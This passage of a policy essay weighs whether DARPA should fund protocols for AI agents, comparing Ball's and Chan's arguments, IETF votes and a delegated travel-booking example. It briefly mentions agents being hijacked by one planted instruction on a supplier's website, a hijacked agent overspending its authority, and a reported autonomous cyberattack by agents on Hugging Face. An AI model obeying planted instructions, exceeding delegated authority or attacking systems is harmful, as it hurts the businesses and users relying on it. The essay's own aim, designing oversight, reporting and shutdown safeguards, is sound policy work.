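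The nine also differ in how many users they need to be useful. A way to reverse payments helps the first bank that adopts it, but an agent ID is useless until other parties recognise it. Agent IDs could spread as slowly as DNSSEC and BGPsec did.

### Ball's argument for a public start

In July 2024, four months before Anthropic published MCP, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that the federal government should help to create new protocols for agents. His argument, in outline:

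1. Agents will strain protocols that people designed for people.
2. Open protocols gave the internet much of its value.
3. Collaboration between government and universities produced those protocols.
4. A working group that includes DARPA and NIST should therefore start work on new ones.

Ball wanted the government to have a role in AI but not to run it. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he served, describes his essay *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* as arguing for an "important—but limited—federal role".

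The first premise has held up well. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) argue in *Beyond the Sum* that digital services built mainly for people are a significant barrier to agents that could otherwise trade on their own. They work for the company Fewsats, and their paper argues for market solutions, but the barriers are easy to find. For example, opening a Gmail account requires a phone number.

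The third premise is only partly about DARPA. Ball's list of protocols includes HTTP, which carries web pages and which Tim Berners-Lee wrote at CERN. CERN is a public laboratory, so HTTP still supports the general point about public institutions, but DARPA did not commission it. The company Netscape created HTTPS, the encrypted version that protects card payments.

The argument also doesn't show that companies would fail to produce the new protocols, even if public bodies produced all the old ones. In July 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that companies would produce them, because neither MCP nor A2A existed yet.

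### Chan's argument for leaving most of it to companies

Alan Chan, the catalogue's lead author, takes up this missing step. Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, amounts to a reply to Ball:

1. People prefer agents that they can control and that can deal with websites and other agents.
2. Companies that sell agents therefore gain from building the infrastructure for both. Websites gain too, because they want to admit useful agents and block malicious ones.
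3. Where companies need a common rule, the IETF and W3C can supply it, largely by extending existing standards.
4. Only governments can give access to their own systems for checking official IDs.
5. Governments should therefore provide that access and monitor the rest, but significant intervention is not yet justified.

Suppose a small firm's agent has to show a new supplier an official ID. A private contractor could write the protocol, but the supplier would need the government's public key to check the ID's signature. DARPA doesn't issue IDs, so the one job that Chan clearly gives to the state would go to bodies such as passport offices and company registries.

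Chan concedes that companies may leave four gaps:

- Security: customers may not notice weak security or pay for anything better, so companies may spend too little on it.
- Neutrality: a company that runs infrastructure and also sells agents could give its own agents faster access.
- Interoperability: a platform could stop an agent from taking its reputation elsewhere, just as a restaurant can't transfer its profile from Yelp to Google.
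- Systemic risk: many businesses might use the same agent to manage their stock, and an attacker could hijack all of them with one planted instruction on a supplier's website.

Chan is fairly optimistic about security, because companies led the move to encrypt web traffic and customers demand more protection after a well-known failure. Systemic risk is a better reason than security for governments to step in, since few customers choose an agent based on how it affects everyone else.

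Chan acknowledges that the post assumes companies respond more or less rationally to incentives, although large ones can be slow, and that it does not consider places with poor internet access. Chan also points out that if companies fail, governments would not necessarily do better. Governments may lack the technical skill, lobbying may weaken what they build, and people may avoid it for fear of surveillance or censorship.

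If companies did fail to build and spread agent infrastructure, Chan suggests that governments could bring them together to write standards, regulate them, or set up institutions to provide it. Chan does not list paying for research, or say who should find out how to build the parts that nobody yet understands.

### How the two forecasts have fared

Companies have built the basic connections, as Chan expected. Fraser Edwards's *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (2026) finds that tool access and communication between agents have largely converged on MCP and A2A. Chan deserves only partial credit for the prediction, because Google had already published A2A when Chan wrote.

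Identity and delegation are much less settled, with "many competing approaches and no clear winner". Edwards runs digital identity companies, so he has a commercial reason to stress this gap, but he compared downloads and programming activity rather than relying on announcements. Web Bot Auth, the most downloaded scheme, identifies the agent but not the person it acts for or what that person has authorised.

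This pattern fits Chan's account of incentives. A website benefits immediately from being able to distinguish useful agents from malicious ones, even if no other website does so, but proof of what a user authorised is valuable only if the agent's maker, the shop and the payment company all accept it. Payment companies have plenty of money at stake and are already competing to supply a standard for this proof, so the lack of a winner may also just mean that the field is young.

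NIST's initiative on agent standards is the closest equivalent to Ball's working group. It began nineteen months after he wrote, when both protocols were already in use. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* summarises a discussion of the initiative in which panellists drew parallels with TCP/IP and HTTPS. But NIST is seeking voluntary standards by consensus, whereas DARPA paid people to design and build TCP/IP.

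Some companies want more government help than Chan thought necessary. TechNet, an association of technology companies, told the Commerce Secretary in its *Letter to Lutnick on Convening AI Agent Stakeholders* (2026) that agents need "standardized approaches to web access", and asked the department to bring stakeholders together through NIST. This is the light form of intervention that Chan kept as a fallback. TechNet did not suggest that the government design anything.

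The standards bodies that Chan relied on have been working on the problem. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, lists six other organisations working on parts of it and finds less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect. At an IETF meeting in Vienna in July 2026, participants considered whether to form a working group on communication between agents and held a non-binding show of hands (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026).

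| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most people in the room wanted a working group but disliked the plan for it. More than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to build anything. The proposal's presenters came from Huawei, Alibaba, China Mobile, Nokia and Cisco. One participant pointed out that MCP and A2A already handle much of this at scale and asked why their developers would rebuild on something new.

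### The part nobody has shown to be safe

Authorisation caused the most interesting doubts at the Vienna meeting. The presenters used the example of an agent booking a business trip, and a version with Maria shows why it is hard:

1. Maria lets her assistant spend up to €900 on a trip.
2. The assistant passes the job to a travel company's agent, which asks an airline's agent for a flight and a hotel's agent for a room.
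3. The hotel's agent needs proof that somebody approved up to €400 for the room. It should not learn that Maria has €900, or it may raise the price.
4. Maria cancels the hotel but keeps the flight. The cancellation has to go through the travel company's agent, which may no longer be running.
5. The hotel charges her €500 anyway. Someone has to establish which agent exceeded its authority and who answers for that agent.

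MCP's access tokens cover only one link in this chain, such as the one between the assistant and Maria's calendar. A rule that each agent passes on fewer rights than it received would not be enough either. Justin Richer, a participant, noted that delegating a job often expands someone's rights within a narrow area. For example, the travel company may be able to book rooms at trade prices that Maria can't get.

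Stephen Farrell, a security researcher, said that this information was very complicated and that there was no proof of concept for handling it safely. He suggested that the group wait for others to produce one. Cullen Jennings of Cisco, one of the presenters, agreed that some uses may not be possible with reasonable security today. DARPA usually funds work much like the proof of concept Farrell said was missing.

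Work on recording what agents did is at an even earlier stage. An agenda from the IETF's November meeting sets aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of possible work on auditing, and bars presentations of solutions.

The newsletter AI Frontiers cites a cyberattack that OpenAI agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It describes the protocols for holding agents accountable as still early. An ID system would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because an agent that breaks into a computer can bypass the identity check. Incident reports, or a way to cut off an agent's access quickly, might have helped other possible targets.

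Ball was right that agents need new protocols but wrong, or at least too pessimistic, about who would write the first ones. Chan was right about that, but the case for doing little more than monitoring has since weakened, because companies are asking the government to convene them and engineers are asking for proofs of concept that nobody has supplied.

### Objections to DARPA as the funder

None of this shows that DARPA is the right public body. It is a Pentagon agency, so its programme managers have to justify a protocol by its use to national security, and they would probably never start one for disputing a hotel bill. Their priorities can also change mid-programme, as they did when DAML turned to military applications.

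On security, though, the armed forces want much the same as everyone else. The Army's Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that read data from its network sensors and act against intruders. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, Lawrence (2026) quotes an official who worried that an adversary could attack "a bunch of agents roaming around". Banks share that worry, and they also want to limit token costs.

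The overlap is smaller for commerce. Agents that defend an Army network all work for the Army, but commercial agents can work for parties with different interests, as the hotel's agent does in Maria's example. Military suppliers and allies also have their own interests, so DARPA could have a defence reason to study bargaining between agents. It has made a small start by calling for a simulated auction market, but research on consumer protection would still need another sponsor.

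### Secrecy and foreign distrust

A foreign company might reasonably hesitate to use an identity system that the Pentagon paid for. NIST has had to withdraw a method for generating random numbers because of suspicions about the NSA. This matters in practice because employees of three Chinese companies helped present the IETF proposal, and a worldwide protocol for agents will need those companies' products to support it.

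But Chinese networks run on TCP/IP, which is well known to have come from DARPA. Outsiders can examine a published protocol and write their own code for it, and they can check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever paid for it. They have much less protection against whoever operates a central directory or holds a master key. DARPA could therefore pay for open designs and let others run any directory. It would have to keep the work unclassified and admit foreign researchers, as it did with TCP but did less often under Tony Tether.

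Plurality's *Policy* describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which public and charitable money would be the main support for basic digital protocols, and civil society and standards bodies would develop them across borders. Foreign companies would probably trust this more than a DARPA programme. But it describes the world in ten years' time, and somebody would have to create the institutions first. ARIA is a civilian alternative that already has a budget, although, like DARPA, it is a national agency.

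### Short programmes and a fast industry

Because DARPA's programmes are short, somebody else has to maintain the results. W3C was a good recipient for the results of DAML. S-BGP had none, and work on secure routing continued partly because Douglas Maughan happened to move to another department. In a programme on agent protocols, DARPA could avoid depending on such luck by naming the body that would maintain the results before it hired the first team.

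Maintenance also requires the ability to correct mistakes. Chan and colleagues worry about "lock-in", where everyone keeps using a bad protocol because anyone who quit on their own would be cut off from the rest. Their example is a 2008 incident in which a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally took it down worldwide through BGP. They want agent infrastructure to have update procedures from the start. DARPA could require its teams to deliver a working update procedure, which would cost little compared with adding one later.

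Industry's speed is a harder problem. With a start on its estimated date in September 2026 and no break between its two phases, MATHBAC would finish in July 2029. MCP's schedule allows for five new versions by then. Even parts of the Pentagon are not waiting for DARPA. The Defense Intelligence Agency adopted MCP while building an AI platform in a 90-day sprint, as Jane Edwards (2026) reported in *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*.

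DARPA's slowness matters most when companies are about to finish the same work, and much less for a problem like the chain of authority in Maria's trip, where the IETF's own participants don't know whether a safe solution exists. Public agencies can also move faster than DARPA has with MATHBAC. ARIA, for example, planned to sign contracts within about four months of opening its call.

### Power over adoption

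In 1983 the Pentagon could cut off any ARPANET host that kept using the old protocol. DARPA has no comparable power over AI agents. Companies own the models and the platforms, and they largely fund the foundation that hosts MCP and A2A.

The Pentagon could still require a protocol in the products it buys, but GOSIP shows that this may not lead agencies to use it. Under GOSIP, agencies bought the required OSI products and carried on using TCP/IP. The Defense Intelligence Agency's choice of MCP suggests a better use of the same money. Buyers could ask for a new safety feature to be added to a protocol they already use, since changing one part of a product is much easier for suppliers than supporting a second protocol.

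DARPA could also favour designs that need little help to spread, such as oversight layers and rollbacks, which Chan and colleagues note are useful even when few others have them. The show of hands in Vienna is discouraging for designs that do need wide adoption, because only 42 people in a room full of protocol engineers were willing to implement the work. A DARPA contract could pay for the first few implementations, but it would not create customers for them.

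### Three jobs DARPA might do

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "protocol research" as one job. DARPA could fund basic theory, build safety protocols that no company expects to profit from, or choose the standard that everyone uses. The arguments for and against are much stronger for some of these jobs than for others.

| Argument | Basic theory | Unprofitable safety protocols | Choosing the standard |
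|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will do it anyway | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Military priorities will distort it | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Foreigners will distrust it | Weak, if DARPA publishes the work | Strong for anything that monitors agents | Strong |
| Programmes are too short | Moderate | Strong, unless someone else will run the system | Strong |
| Industry moves faster | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
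| DARPA can't make anyone adopt it | Weak | Strong | Strong |

The case for DARPA funding is strongest for basic theory. One useful result would be a method of passing authority along a chain of agents, with a proof that a hijacked agent in the middle can't spend more than Maria allowed. Another would be a way to cancel one part of a job when some of the agents have stopped running. All agent companies would benefit about equally from either method, so the spillover argument fully applies. Chan's argument about incentives doesn't apply here, because it concerns infrastructure that companies already know how to build.

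Theoretical work can still go unused, as when FIPA's language had a precise logic that programmers could not implement efficiently and mostly ignored. DARPA often pays several teams to build and test prototypes, which offers some protection against this. NSF or ARIA could fund the same mathematics, and foreign researchers might prefer them. The case for DARPA in particular therefore depends on its willingness to fund rival prototypes, but MATHBAC, which leaves out authorisation altogether, has not yet used that approach on the problem.

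Safety protocols are a harder case, because the people who would pay for them are often not the ones who would benefit. Suppose 40 companies use the same stock-ordering agent, and an attack on it costs each company €100,000. If the first victim reports the attack at once, the other 39 can switch the agent off and save €3.9 million between them. But the victim has already lost its money, so it gains nothing by reporting and may lose customers if the news gets out. The agent's developer would want to know, but may not see the damage because it happens on other companies' systems.

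DARPA could fund a reporting system that hides the victim's name, rejects false reports and works at the speed of agents, and it could hire people to attack it. But a regulator would have to make reporting compulsory, and regulators often act late. According to Chan, after the crash of 1987 the United States standardised the "circuit breakers" that halt share trading, and it set up a council to watch for risks across the financial system only after the crisis of 2008. Research done beforehand would at least give a regulator a tested design to adopt after the first serious failure involving agents.

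Parnes (2026) complains in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, would help some victims, but Chan and colleagues warn that developers may take less care if somebody else pays to undo their agents' mistakes. One remedy is to make users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss. DARPA has no special skill in setting such terms, so it would need a partner, such as a bank regulator, from the beginning. The Pentagon could be the first to use reporting and shutdown systems, since it is about to run many agents.

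DARPA should not choose which agent protocol becomes the standard. It did in effect choose TCP/IP, but for a network that belonged to the Pentagon and had about 200 hosts to convert. Large companies already back MCP and A2A, and a DARPA rival would arrive late, without users, and with a military sponsor that some of the necessary adopters distrust. If the company protocols prove insecure or unfair to outsiders, a regulator or standards body could correct them better than DARPA could.

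Ball's proposal combined these jobs by putting DARPA and NIST in one working group to start new protocols. The two agencies could do more by working in sequence. DARPA's teams could build and attack several methods of delegating authority, then publish the results, including the failures. NIST could then present the methods that withstood the attacks to TechNet's members and the IETF, who would remain free to reject them.
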